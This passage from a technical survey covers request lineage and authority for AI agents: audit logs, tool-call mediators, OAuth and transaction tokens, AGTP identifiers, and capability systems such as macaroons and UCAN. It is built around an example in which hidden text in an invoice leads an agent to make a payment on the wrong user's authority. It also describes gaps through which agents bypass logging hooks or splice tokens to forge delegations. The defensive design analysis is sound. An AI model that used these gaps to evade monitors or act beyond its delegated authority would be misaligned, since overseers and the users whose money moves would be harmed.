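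The system's other limit is that its guarantees cover only one agent per environment. Each log has at most one intention in progress at a time, so the order of its actions is always clear, but two agents with separate logs have no common order for their payments. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest dividing the environment between agents, assigning roles or using locks, and leave the details to future work.

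### K-Veritas

K-Veritas records several agents in one log. Keita and Homan (2026, *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*) built it mainly to prove that published results came from real runs, and extended it to agents. They want a record in which nobody, including the agent and its operator, can later deny or change who performed an action, its inputs and outputs, or its position in the order without a verifier finding the altered entry.

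A session starts with a designation, a rule that lists the kinds of action to record, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the starting of subagents. A server whose key the operator does not hold signs an opening entry containing the designation, the session's identity and the start time. This signature stops the operator from narrowing the designation afterwards. Each later entry names the agent that acted, contains digests of its inputs and outputs, and joins a hash chain that begins with the hash of the opening entry. When the session closes, the server signs the last digest, which stops anyone from dropping the final entries. The server receives only hashes, so the content stays hidden from it. A verifier checks both signatures, recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that fails.

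Every entry also includes the top-level agent for the action, and an entry for starting a subagent includes the new subagent's identifier. A verifier can use these to build a tree of subagents under each top-level agent. Reassigning an action to another agent, or a subagent to another parent, would break the chain.

As with instance identifiers, the forest shows whose execution made the payment only if the platform starts a new subagent for each request. The chain puts concurrent actions into a single sequence, even though Keita and Homan describe these actions as only partially ordered, so it cannot separate two requests when the same agent handles both.

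They also claim that no designated action can take effect unlogged. A hook, a piece of code at the point where each agent calls its tools, commits the log entry before it lets the action proceed. Telling an agent to keep its own log would not guarantee this, since a bug could cause the agent to skip an entry. The claim holds only where the action is designated and the agent has no way to take it except through the hook. If an agent runs a script that contacts the payments service, the hook can record the command that started the script but not the payment. Keita and Homan also concede, in discussing experiments, that a compromised operating system can feed false data to an observer running on top of it.

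The paper reports results only for experiments. The public registry held 43 sealed records from fields including machine learning, databases and robotics. Hardware measurements from a 41-minute training run scored 0.96 on a check of whether they moved together as expected for a single computation. A 1.8-second run was reported as having too few measurements to judge. The paper reports no tests of the agent log, so its delay, its behavior with many agents at once and its resistance to bypass are unknown.

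### Bypasses, delays and calls without a known request

Many mediators sit between the agent and its tools, as K-Veritas's hook does. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor in this position sees only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor sits outside the agent's isolated environment, at the layer that handles all input and output, so it covers a script's network traffic as well as the command that started the script. However, it may not be able to distinguish a payment from any other encrypted connection unless it can read the traffic. Earlier monitors also expect structured calls with explicit targets, while an agent at a command line can run almost anything. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by letting the commands run but holding back their file changes and network requests until its policy permits every action so far. The mediator must hold a payment in the same way, because it cannot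 reverse the payment once the bank has received it.

Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype with 10,000 altered records and 10,000 writes that bypassed the gateway, their name for the component that allows or denies actions. Their validator rejected all of them. They note that this result follows from the design and does not measure security. The validator can reject a recorded write that lacks the gateway's approval, but it cannot detect a write that was never recorded.

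The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each execution, an increase of 65.9% for a minimal operation that takes 4.1 milliseconds but only 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel operations. This delay hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for its model. A more serious problem is that the system depends on a single gateway, and if it stops, no payments go out. The security proof covers one logical gateway. The paper leaves open how several gateways would agree on each decision and how to order concurrent contracts that use the same resource.

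For the accounts agent, the biggest weakness is that a mediator may intercept every call and still be unable to identify the request behind it. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) measures a version of this problem. A common kind of mediator tracks where each value in a call came from and blocks values from untrusted content. The paper tested one against 50 attacks in which the call used a trusted value that the user had never asked for. All 50 got through. The paper's own mediator, IntentFlow, also compares each call with an intent contract, which states what the user's request allows, and it stopped all 50. A stricter check, modeled on an earlier defense called CaMeL, stopped them too but rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. The test supplied IntentFlow with correct statements of intent, so its result doesn't account for the difficulty of writing a correct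 contract.

In *Agenra* (2026), the application validates the contract against the authenticated request and installs it as rules that tool responses cannot rewrite. Hidden text in invoice 17 therefore cannot add a payment to Alice's contract. However, *Kairos* argues that a monitor can only approximate where data came from and cannot specify a user's intent in advance. A monitor that must either allow or refuse an action will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

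For Alice and Bob, the mediator would hold two valid contracts, one that forbids paying invoice 17 and one that permits it. When the call arrives over a connection that both executions share, the mediator has to decide which contract applies. It can require a separate connection for each execution, which restores much of the isolation the agent was supposed to work without, or require every call to carry evidence of which request it belongs to.

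## Sending signed identifiers and delegation chains with each request

The payments service may belong to a bank rather than to the company that runs the accounts agent. The bank receives only the message and cannot inspect the company's containers or read its mediator's log. For the bank to learn which agent is acting, for whom and under which request, the message must include those facts in a form the bank can check. This is the main argument for explicit lineage, where lineage is the chain of steps from the original request to an action.

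Most designs include a lineage identifier, a value set when the original request arrives and repeated in every step that follows from it. If Bob asks an agent to summarize invoice 17 and separately asks it to pay the invoice, both requests have the same user and agent identities, but the lineage identifier can distinguish them.

### Trace identifiers

Engineers already use such identifiers to debug systems made of many services. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a header for web requests that contains a 16-byte trace identifier and an 8-byte identifier for the step that made the call. Each service copies the trace identifier into its own calls, along with a new step identifier. Engineers can later rebuild the whole tree of calls from the collected logs.

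Trace Context values are unsigned, so any program can invent one or copy one from another message. If the execution handling Alice's request sends the trace identifier of Bob's request, the payments service cannot detect the mismatch. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, consider Trace Context a possible basis for auditing agents, but say it needs to be extended to cover identity, delegation and authorization. In one of their examples, an access token contains the trace identifier, the identifier of the event that led to the call, and a list of the parties from the user to the agent. If the issuer signs the token, the agent cannot alter these values, although it can still attach the wrong token.

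### "Speaks for" and "quoting"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), by Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi and colleagues, presents a logic for messages that one party sends on behalf of another. In this logic, a principal is anything that can make a statement, whether a person, a program or a key. If principal A "speaks for" principal B, a receiver may treat every statement by A as a statement by B. For example, a signing key speaks for its owner.

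The accounts agent should not speak for Bob, because then everything it sent, including messages that Alice caused, would count as Bob's own. The logic has a weaker relation for this case, called quoting. "A quoting B", written A | B, is a principal in its own right:

(A | B) says *s* means A says (B says *s*)

An agent can quote Bob without his knowledge, so Lampson and colleagues add a stronger form, "A for B", which requires that B has delegated to A. The payments service could let "agent for Bob" pay invoice 17 and let "agent for Alice" only read it. Hardy's compiler had no such way to state whose authority it was using for each file.

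Every conclusion in the logic depends on the premise that the agent quoted Bob. If the agent quoted him by mistake while working for Alice, the rest of the reasoning is still valid and the payment goes through. "Agent for Bob" also covers both of Bob's requests, so it doesn't identify which one the agent was handling. One remedy is to treat each request as a principal with its own permissions and have the agent quote the request instead of the person. A signed lineage identifier does roughly this.

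### The actor field in OAuth Token Exchange

IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) put part of this theory into a widely used standard. It lets a program, such as an agent, trade one token for another, usually to call another service. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it is working for (say, Bob), and can add an actor token, which represents the agent itself. If the agent sends only the subject token, the server can issue an impersonation token that names Bob but not the agent. If it sends both, the server can issue a token whose `sub` field names Bob and whose `act` field names the agent.

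The `act` field contains only facts that identify the actor, so an expiry time or audience would have no meaning there. If the accounts agent passes its work to a second agent, the server can nest the old `act`, which names the accounts agent, inside a new one that names the second agent. This gives the receiver a history of the delegation, but the standard calls earlier actors "informational only" and requires the receiver to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The payments service therefore cannot refuse a payment on the grounds that an agent it distrusts appears earlier in the chain.

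The `may_act` field names a party allowed to become the actor. The authorization server can use it to refuse an exchange by an agent that Bob never approved. The field does not separate Bob's requests from Alice's, because the agent confusing them is the accounts agent, which Bob approved.

None of these fields identifies a request. While working for Alice, the accounts agent could submit Bob's subject token with its own actor token and receive a properly signed token stating that it acts for Bob. Both submitted tokens would be valid, and the standard does not require the server to check that they belong to the same piece of work. A compromised agent can deliberately combine a subject token from one workflow with an actor token from another to obtain a signed record of a delegation that never took place.

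*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) defines the `act` field more precisely. The field must also name the authority that assigned the actor's identifier, so that two companies can each have an "agent-1" without confusion. It should include the type of actor, such as `ai_agent`, and can include the actor's key. In the draft's example, a person books a business trip through an agent and a tool at another company. The second company's authorization server checks the first company's token and issues its own, keeping the traveler in `sub` and the agent in `act`. A bank could accept the accounts agent's messages in the same way. The draft specifies how an issuer expresses who the actor is, but leaves each issuer to determine that.

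### A transaction token for Bob's request

Transaction Tokens, another OAuth design, do identify a piece of work. Each is a short-lived, signed token that describes one transaction inside one trust domain, a set of systems with a common security policy. A single service in the domain issues all the tokens. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds fields for agents.

Suppose staff send requests through a company portal, which obtains a token for each request before passing the request to the accounts agent. The token for Bob's request might contain the following.

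```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.company.example",
  "aud": "company.example",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "txn": "request-b-7f3a",
  "sub": "bob@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" },
  "scope": "invoice.pay",
  "tctx": { "action": "pay", "invoice": "17" },
  "req_wl": "portal.company.example",
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "originator": "accounts-agent",
    "current_actor": "accounts-agent",
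    "chain_metadata": { "hop_count": 1 }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss`, `aud` | The service that issued the token, and the trust domain in which it is valid |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, here five minutes apart |
| `txn` | The identifier of the transaction, which serves as the lineage identifier |
| `sub`, `act` | The person, and the agent to which that person delegated |
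| `scope`, `tctx` | The permitted kind of operation, and the details of this transaction |
| `req_wl` | The programs that have requested a token for this transaction |
| `agentic_ctx` | The first agent in the chain, the current one, and the number of agents so far |

The token for Alice's request would have a different `txn`, her name in `sub`, and the scope `invoice.read`.

When the payments service receives "pay invoice 17" with a token attached, it has to make the checks below. The first five adapt those that *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) requires of a recipient.

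1. Verify the issuer's signature, and confirm that the service trusts this issuer.
2. Confirm that the token is of the expected type and has every required field.
3. Confirm that the token has not expired, and apply the service's rules on reuse.
4. Confirm that `aud` covers this service.
5. Authenticate the sender, and confirm that it is the current actor in the token.
6. Confirm that `scope` allows payments, and that the action and invoice number in the message match `tctx`.
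7. Store the `txn` value with the payment.

These checks stop the hidden-text attack if the agent's program keeps each request's token with that request's execution and attaches it without involving the model. When Alice's execution attempts a payment, the program attaches Alice's token, and the payments service rejects the payment at step 6. The checks also separate Bob's two requests, because the token for his summary does not allow a payment.

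If a bug or an attacker attaches Bob's payment token to Alice's action, every check passes. This token can do less damage than an ordinary access token because it allows only the payment of invoice 17 within five minutes. But it could still release the money before the goods arrive, against Bob's instructions. The five-minute limit is also a problem for honest agents, because goods can take weeks to arrive. Prasad and colleagues address this with a refresh, which gives the same actor a new expiry time without changing the chain.

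Which request a token identifies depends on when the issuer creates it. In the example, the portal obtains the token before the agent sees the request. When an agent outside the company calls in, Raut's procedure creates the token only once the call reaches the company's gateway, so the `txn` value identifies the agent's call rather than the instruction a person gave the agent. An agent that had already mixed up two users would get a valid token for the wrong user.

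If the accounts agent hands the work to another agent inside the company, that agent should request a replacement token before calling anything else. The issuer must keep `txn`, `sub`, `aud` and `act` unchanged and can only narrow `scope`. It adds the new agent's program to `req_wl`, updates the current actor and raises the count by one. If some agents skip this step and forward the token unchanged, the count is only a minimum.

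Raut also includes an optional field for the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. Suppose a poorly vetted outside agent gets a trusted internal agent to make a payment. The token still shows the outside agent's low level, so the payments service can refuse the request. Services can therefore use a request's history in access decisions without a list of every agent that took part. The issuer must not rely on what an agent reports about itself for any field that affects these decisions.

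### One issuer's assertion or a signature at every hop

The receiver of Bob's token has only one signature, the issuer's, for the entire history. Prasad and colleagues call this kind of chain "declared". In their design, the authorization server creates a random lineage identifier of at least 122 bits when the workflow starts, and every later token repeats it. The server adds an actor to the chain when that actor takes an action directed at another recipient, and it never removes or reorders earlier actors. When a token reveals the whole chain, the receiver may base access decisions on the chain, which plain Token Exchange does not allow. The chain's accuracy depends on no actor colluding with its own authorization server, because a dishonest server could add or drop entries.

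An alternative is a "verified" chain, in which each actor also signs a proof. The proof covers the workflow, the state the server last accepted, the part of the chain the actor is allowed to see, and the intended next recipient. The token carries a running cryptographic commitment to these proofs, which ties each step to the one before it.

*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) puts a list of signed records in the token, one for each time an agent passed authority to another. Each record identifies both agents and gives the time. It can also include the policy that limits the second agent, a plain-language description, and a reference to evidence of the user's original consent. The authorization server must sign every record. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server cannot forge a delegation alone and the agent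 cannot later deny having made one.

The receiver verifies the server's signature on each record and checks that the records connect, that their times are in order and that permissions never widen. It must also trace the chain back to a valid token that the user authorized directly. Revoking the identity credential of any agent in the chain invalidates the whole chain. Liu and colleagues recommend a limit of five hops. Each hop requires a call to the authorization server, whereas the holder of a macaroon or a Biscuit, two other kinds of token, can narrow its permissions without contacting a server.

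The agent's own signature is optional, so a chain that meets the draft's rules may still depend on trusting the server. The earliest record in one of the draft's sample chains has no agent signature.

In another sample, a user presses a button to let a shopping assistant "manage cart". The assistant passes authority to a second agent, which passes it to a third, which checks the stock of item 123. The token includes a note that the agents took the user's "manage cart" to include inventory operations, with the stretch in meaning rated "medium". The signatures establish who passed authority to whom, but even with more signatures, the agents' interpretation would be the only link between the user's request and the stock check.

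In the case of Alice and Bob, the extra signatures come from the same agent that mixed up their requests. Suppose the accounts agent passes Alice's work to a payment agent but cites Bob's consent as the origin, and signs that record without detecting the error. The authorization server also signs, because Bob's token is valid and the permission is within its limits, and the payments service accepts the chain. A signature at every hop is more useful in an investigation, since it identifies the agent that made the false link and shows that the server did not introduce it.

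### What `action_ref` covers

A different proposal gives each action an identifier that anyone can recompute. Etcheverry and Ives (2026), in *Action Reference*, define `action_ref` as the SHA-256 digest of four values: the agent, the type of action, its scope and the time in milliseconds. To make sure that everyone hashes the same bytes, they fix the order of the fields, the spacing and the time format. For the payment in the running example, the input could be this string, written on one line:

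```json
{"action_type":"payment.send","agent_id":"accounts-agent","scope":"invoice:17","timestamp":"2026-12-05T10:00:00.000Z"}
```

The string doesn't identify Alice, Bob or a request, and the rules don't allow a fifth field. If the agent sends the message at the same millisecond, the string and its digest are the same whichever request led to it. Sending it at another time would change the digest, but only because the time is different.

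The scope is free text, so a company could write the request's identifier into it, for example "invoice:17:request-b". But Etcheverry and Ives recommend that verifiers take the scope from the agent that carries out the action, so the link to the request would again depend on that agent.

Etcheverry and Ives pair `action_ref` with a second digest, `authorization_ref`, which covers the `action_ref`, the authorized scope, the time of the decision and the policy. Someone independent of the agent must sign the decision. A verifier can then confirm that the recorded action is the one that was approved. Neither digest has a field for the request, and Etcheverry and Ives note that `action_ref` alone does not prevent replay.

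An `action_ref` lets a policy check, a payment receipt and an audit log refer to the same action without sharing a database or relying on each other's numbering. Adding a signed lineage identifier to the record would connect the action to a request, and the strength of that connection would depend on the lineage identifier.

### The AGTP identifiers

The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), a proposed protocol for agents' messages, has a much larger set of identifiers. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) arranges them in four layers and links them with a hash.

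| Layer | Identifiers | What they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Agent-ID, Owner-ID | The agent, and the person or organization accountable for it |
| Context | Session-ID, Task-ID | A session, and a task that spans several calls |
| Interaction | Request-ID, Response-ID, Action-ID | One call, the answer to it, and the action taken |
| Governance | Evaluation-ID, Decision-ID | The policy check before the action, and its verdict |
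| Hash of the record | Audit-ID | The signed record that contains the other identifiers |

The Request-ID does not solve the Alice and Bob problem, because the calling agent creates a new one for each call. When the accounts agent asks for a payment, the Request-ID identifies that call, not Bob's instruction. The Owner-ID does not help either, because it identifies the company accountable for the agent. If the server has validated a credential from an outside identity provider, the record can include the person behind a call. This distinguishes Alice from Bob, but not Bob's two requests from each other.

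The Task-ID comes closest to a lineage identifier, because every call in a task has to repeat it. But it is optional, and the agent attaches it. If the agent puts the Task-ID of Bob's request on a call that Alice's request caused, the signed record will link the call to the wrong request.

Each record also includes the Audit-ID of the same agent's previous record, so each agent's records form a single hash chain. Records of Alice's and Bob's requests are interleaved in that chain, as they are in a mediator's log. When an action continues the work of a different agent, its record must point to that agent's record. Hood has no corresponding rule for two executions of the same agent.

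### The AUDIT proposal

Of these formats, only Trace Context and Token Exchange are finished standards. The OAuth working group was still drafting the base specification for Transaction Tokens in July 2026, and the others are proposals by individuals. The identifiers `txn`, `acti` (Prasad and colleagues' lineage identifier), Task-ID and the trace identifier of Kühlewind and Birkholz all serve roughly the same purpose under different rules. A bank that dealt with many companies' agents would need those companies to agree on one.

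*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request for an IETF session on forming a working group to define common audit records and a way to pass their context from one service to the next. Kühlewind argues that existing logs, tracing systems and authorization frameworks each capture part of an agent's activity, but offer no shared way to connect a user's intent with the delegations and actions that follow. The proposal lists six working groups whose technology overlaps with the plan, including OAuth and WIMSE.

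The IETF declined the request on July 6 without stating a reason in its public record of the proposal. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture in September, and Flanagan reports that a session on AUDIT took place in November at the IETF's 127th meeting in San Francisco.

Their architecture is designed to let an auditor establish afterwards what happened. Using the records to block an action in progress, which the payments service needs, is out of scope. In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be canceled. The request passed through the user's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and without linked records the user cannot find out which of them went wrong.

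The agent is not a trusted party in this design. The user's side, the agent and the service keep separate records, and the service records each request as it arrived, not as the agent describes it. An auditor can compare these records, which would expose an agent that denied sending a payment. The comparison would not necessarily expose an agent that cited the wrong request, because the service would record whatever identifier it received.

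### The privacy objection

Auditors can use identifiers to trace a request, but others can use the same identifiers to track a person. Flanagan worries that services could use them to connect someone's activities in different parts of life. Web tracking already does this to some extent, but an agent's messages can reveal more than a list of visited pages. She gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and allows them to attend a job interview without their current employer finding out. No company involved needs all of those facts, but someone could use a shared identifier to piece them together.

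Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that a lineage passed to another organization reveals that a workflow exists, roughly how large it is, how its steps branch and who took part earlier. They add that operators of tracing systems already use such data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

Prasad and colleagues let a company choose whether the delegation chain reveals every actor, a selection, or only the current one. The user's name can be an alias that is valid for one workflow or one recipient. Even with the least disclosure, every service in a workflow receives the same lineage identifier, so two services that compare their records can tell that they worked on the same request. They cannot use that identifier to connect the request with the person's other requests, because each workflow gets a new one. AGTP offers less protection against this kind of linking,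 because an Agent-ID lasts as long as the agent does. Hood suggests that owners who want to keep activities separate use several agents under separate Owner-IDs.

The other response is to confine identifiers to one domain. Raut requires the issuer to remove internal details, such as which machine the agent runs on, when a Transaction Token leaves the company. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain at the boundary with an opaque identifier that only the originating company can look up. They also propose giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it.

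These measures give the bank less than it wanted from explicit lineage. With a separate opaque identifier for each request, the bank can still distinguish Bob's two requests and cite the right one in a dispute. But it can no longer check for itself who made the request or which agents handled it, and must rely on the company's signed assurance that this request permits the payment. With an encrypted identifier, the bank may not be able to distinguish the requests until an auditor steps in, after the payment has gone through.

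## Handing over limited authority instead of checking who asked

A bank that cannot find out who made a request can still check whether the request authorizes the payment. Supporters of object capabilities think services should have been checking this all along. They rely on the capability, Hardy's single, unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants access to it. Each request should include a capability for everything the requester wants the receiver to use. If the receiver acts only with those capabilities, it does not need to know who sent them.

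The idea dates from the 1960s. A 1966 design for computers with many simultaneous users gave each running computation its own list of capabilities and let it use only what was on that list. Two processes with separate lists counted as separate computations, even if the lists had the same contents.

In *You've Got the Wrong Use Case*, a talk to a W3C group in January, Karp (2026) distinguishes capabilities from identity-based systems by when each step happens. An identity-based service authenticates the sender when a request arrives and then looks up what that sender may do. With capabilities, someone on the user's side has already decided what the sender may do before the request, and the service only decides whether the capability covers the action.

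### Hardy's compiler and invoice 17 with capabilities

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because the user supplied the file's name and the compiler used its own permission to write to it. In the version Hardy recommends, the compiler has a capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who knows the billing file's name but lacks permission to write to it has no capability to pass, so the compiler cannot write to it for that user. Hardy's team found that their capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, though they had feared that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage.

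The accounts agent would likewise start with no right to pay anything. Alice's request would include a capability to read invoice 17, and Bob's would include one to pay it. If hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to attempt a payment while working for Alice, the payments service refuses, provided the agent uses only the capabilities that came with her request. This also separates Bob's two requests, as long as his request for a summary includes only a capability to read.

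Capabilities also suit the agent that pays a week's invoices in one batch. Each approver can supply a capability for one invoice, and the agent can present these capabilities one at a time without needing a separate container for each approver.

The protection depends on how narrow the capabilities are. If Bob gives the agent a capability to pay any invoice, the agent has to choose the invoice separately, and Alice's request can influence the choice. Bucci and colleagues trace the confused deputy problem to this separation between naming a resource and having permission to use it. They propose that the holder of a broad capability derive a narrower one for the single resource it needs and send only that.

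### Macaroons

Attenuation means passing on the same authority or less, for example by deriving a narrower capability from a broader one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer, using only HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key. Asking the issuer for a narrower credential each time would add a delay and fail when the issuer is unreachable.

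Suppose the payments service issues the company's portal a macaroon that covers all the company's invoices. *K* is a secret key that only the payments service has, and *n* is a random identifier.

| Who adds the text | Text | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Payments service | *n* | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*) |
| Portal, for Bob's request | operation = pay | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "operation = pay") |
| Portal, for Bob's request | invoice = 17 | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "invoice = 17") |
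| Accounts agent, for a subagent | time < 17:00 | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time < 17:00") |

Each party passes on all the text but only the latest signature. The accounts agent therefore receives *s*₂ from the portal, and the subagent receives *s*₃ from the accounts agent. When the subagent asks for the payment, the payments service recomputes the signatures from *K* and the text, and compares the last one with the signature it received. It then checks that the payment satisfies every restriction (called a caveat).

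The subagent cannot remove the time limit, because it would need *s*₂, and nobody can feasibly compute *s*₂ from *s*₃. It could add the caveat "invoice = 18", but every caveat has to hold and no payment is for both invoices, so the result would permit nothing.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, which Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. Bob's macaroon could require the warehouse's confirmation that the goods have arrived. If the agent used this macaroon while working for Alice, before the warehouse had confirmed the arrival, the payments service would refuse the payment even though it could not tell whose request was behind it.

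Only a service that knows *K* can verify a macaroon, so an outside auditor cannot. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so a thief can use a stolen one unless a caveat requires further proof.

### Biscuit and UCAN

Biscuit, a token format with a similar purpose, replaces the shared secret with signatures. The issuer signs a token's first block, which grants rights, and any holder can append a block of further checks to narrow those rights without contacting the issuer. Each signature covers the block's content and the public key for the next block. The token includes the matching private key, so the current holder can sign one more block. Changing or removing an earlier block breaks the chain of signatures. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole token. A holder can also seal the token to prevent anyone from adding more blocks.

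In UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network), each step is a separate signed certificate, called a delegation, made out to a particular key. A UCAN delegation contains a subject (whose authority it passes on), a command and a policy that limits the command's arguments. Suppose the company delegates the command `/invoice/pay` to Bob, and Bob delegates it to the accounts agent with the policy `["==", ".invoice", 17]`. To pay, the agent signs an invocation, whose main fields might look like this:

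```json
{
  "iss": "did:example:accounts-agent",
  "sub": "did:example:company",
  "cmd": "/invoice/pay",
  "args": { "invoice": 17 },
  "prf": ["company-to-bob", "bob-to-agent"]
}
```

The `iss` field names the sender, and `prf` lists the delegations the sender relies on. The payments service verifies every signature, checks that the delegations lead from the company to the agent and that none grants more authority than the one before it, and checks the arguments against the policy. A thief who copies the delegations can't use them without the agent's private key. If Bob issues a new delegation for each request, the `prf` field also shows which request's authority the agent used.

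One signature should cover both the action and the delegations. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes a deployed system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions, and the developers fixed this with a single signature over both.

OAuth developers are borrowing the same approach. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September internet draft, argues that the `act` field cannot stop permissions from widening over two or more delegations. The draft's scheme cryptographically links each delegation to its parent, so a service can check offline that no delegation has broader permissions or a later expiry time than its parent.

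### Who is responsible? The Horton protocol

An access list ties every action to a user, so a company can suspend someone who causes harm, but a plain capability works for whoever holds it. A critic in the mailing-list thread *Do capabilities work?* complained that nobody can answer questions such as "who could have read the file?" without significant help from the system.

In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), Miller, Donnelley and Karp accept that earlier replies had not refuted this criticism. They answer it with Horton, a protocol that adds records of responsibility to a capability system without changing the programs that use it.

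Suppose the accounts agent, the payments service and an invoice store belong to three organizations that do not fully trust each other. The agent wants the payments service to pay an invoice, so it must give the service access to the invoice record in the store. Each organization places intermediary programs around its own software. A proxy handles outgoing messages and is labeled with the party responsible for serving them. A stub handles incoming messages and is labeled with the party responsible for sending them. The agent already has one proxy for the payments service and another for the store. The protocol then runs as follows.

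1. The agent sends "pay" with its reference to the invoice record. Its payments proxy intercepts the message and finds that the reference leads to the store.
2. The proxy asks the store to create access for the payments service.
3. The store creates a new stub labeled with the payments service's identity, and can log that the agent asked for it. It returns the stub to the agent in a package that only the payments service can open.
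4. The agent's proxy logs the request and sends it, with the package, to the payments service's stub.
5. That stub opens the package, creates a proxy labeled with the store's identity, and logs that the agent is responsible for the request.
6. The payments program receives "pay" and uses the new proxy to read the invoice.

The payments service now has a record of who made the call, and the store has a record of who passed on the right to read the invoice. The store attributes everything that arrives through the new stub to the payments service, and can shut that stub without cutting off the agent. If the agent had shared its own access, the store would have attributed the payments service's actions to the agent.

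The package prevents two kinds of fraud. If the agent could open it, it could send messages through the new stub and have the store blame the payments service. Sealing the stub so that only the payments service can open it would stop this, but the agent could still make a fake stub, seal it the same way and present it as the store's. Horton therefore adds an exchange in which the payments service calls a function contained in the package, passing it a sealed box that only the store can open. The store uses the contents of the box to deliver the real stub.

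These logs help each party decide whom to keep dealing with, but they don't prove anything to outsiders. Miller and colleagues deliberately avoid creating such proof, and accept that a party can put false entries in its own log. Horton also assigns responsibility to parties, not requests, so the payments service logs the same name whether the accounts agent is serving Alice or Bob.

Certificates such as UCAN's already record who delegated to whom. Karp (2025) says in *A thought on principals* that this makes assigning responsibility more direct than in the object-reference systems for which he and his coauthors designed Horton. Bucci and colleagues explain that if the last holder in a chain misuses a permission, the first delegator holds the second party responsible, the second holds the third responsible, and so on, and nobody needs to know the whole chain. Karp (2026) adds in an April mailing-list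 message that opaque identifiers are enough for this, which partly answers the privacy objection to delegation chains.

### Holding capabilities from two requests

One hazard in Karp's talk resembles the Alice and Bob problem. Two people each give a third person access to the same resource, and an observer cannot tell which of the two a later action is for. Karp says the third person should use the capability granted by the person they are acting for.

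An honest and careful deputy can follow this rule, but the receiver cannot check that it did. As with Bob's transaction token, the payments service would accept his capability even if the agent used it while working for Alice. A deputy that uses only what came with the request cannot be confused, but it is hard to ensure that the deputy does so.

A conventional program can meet the condition through its structure. The function that handles Alice's request receives her capabilities as arguments, and in a suitable programming language it cannot reach Bob's unless some code passes them to it. A language model does not separate two requests in the same prompt this way, so if both capabilities are in the prompt, the model can copy either one. A company can protect the capabilities from theft by keeping them outside the model and letting it refer to them by number. But if the model then selects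 Bob's capability, the program around it cannot determine whether Bob's request or the hidden text in Alice's invoice led to that choice. Bucci uses the name "Confused deputy 2.0" for a related failure, in which a crafted input redirects an agent without breaking any access rule.

Capabilities therefore work best when combined with some isolation. Each request needs its own model context and its own list of capabilities outside the model, much as in the 1966 design. Adding capabilities to isolation lets the limits on Bob's request pass along with the work to other agents and services.

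A rule against combining capabilities from different people would be too strict. In another of Karp's cases, two people each grant access to a different resource, and the recipient needs both for a single call. But Bucci warns that such combinations can exceed what either person intended, and that somebody has to evaluate the combined authority when the agent acts.

### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's 2026 reports

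Karp edits the foundation's report on the problem of delegation, by Bucci and colleagues, and contributed to its threat model and to a comparison of existing specifications. The working group agreed on the comparison, *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, on November 17, 2026, with the steering committee's approval still pending. In it, Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) evaluate UCAN and a related certificate format, zCaps, against criteria that include narrowing, resistance to confused deputies, chains of delegation, verification across organizations, and revocation. Both formats meet all five. OAuth meets the confused deputy criterion only partly, because its tokens need not name the resource. Cedar and AuthZEN, which decide from the sender's identity, fail it.

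UCAN and zCaps score only "partial" on accountability. Their signatures show which key delegated to which, but their formats do not distinguish an agent from the person or company behind it. KYA-OS, a version of zCaps that adds this distinction, meets the accountability criterion but scores only "partial" on verification across organizations and on revocation.

Like Kasselman and colleagues, Zagidulin and Caballero want a component outside the model to hold an agent's keys. They also call bearer tokens dangerous at any layer, because the tokens tend to end up in logs and in the text that models read. This objection applies to plain macaroons and to Biscuit tokens that any holder can use.

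Karp proposes an "Agent Policy Enforcer", an ordinary program that keeps the secrets and uses them at the agent's request. In the extreme version, the agent can communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer, which can block dangerous requests. The enforcer would then be a mediator, with a mediator's difficulty in working out which request a call belongs to.

The reports express more doubt about responsibility than the Horton paper did. Bucci and colleagues argue that an agent can never be the responsible party, and that tracking responsibility loses almost all its benefit because nobody can punish an agent. They also think it may be unfair to blame the person who wrote the prompt, since an innocuous prompt can lead an agent to do something harmful. Nobody can know in advance which permissions an agent will need, and if it asks for each one, people tire of the questions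 and start approving everything.

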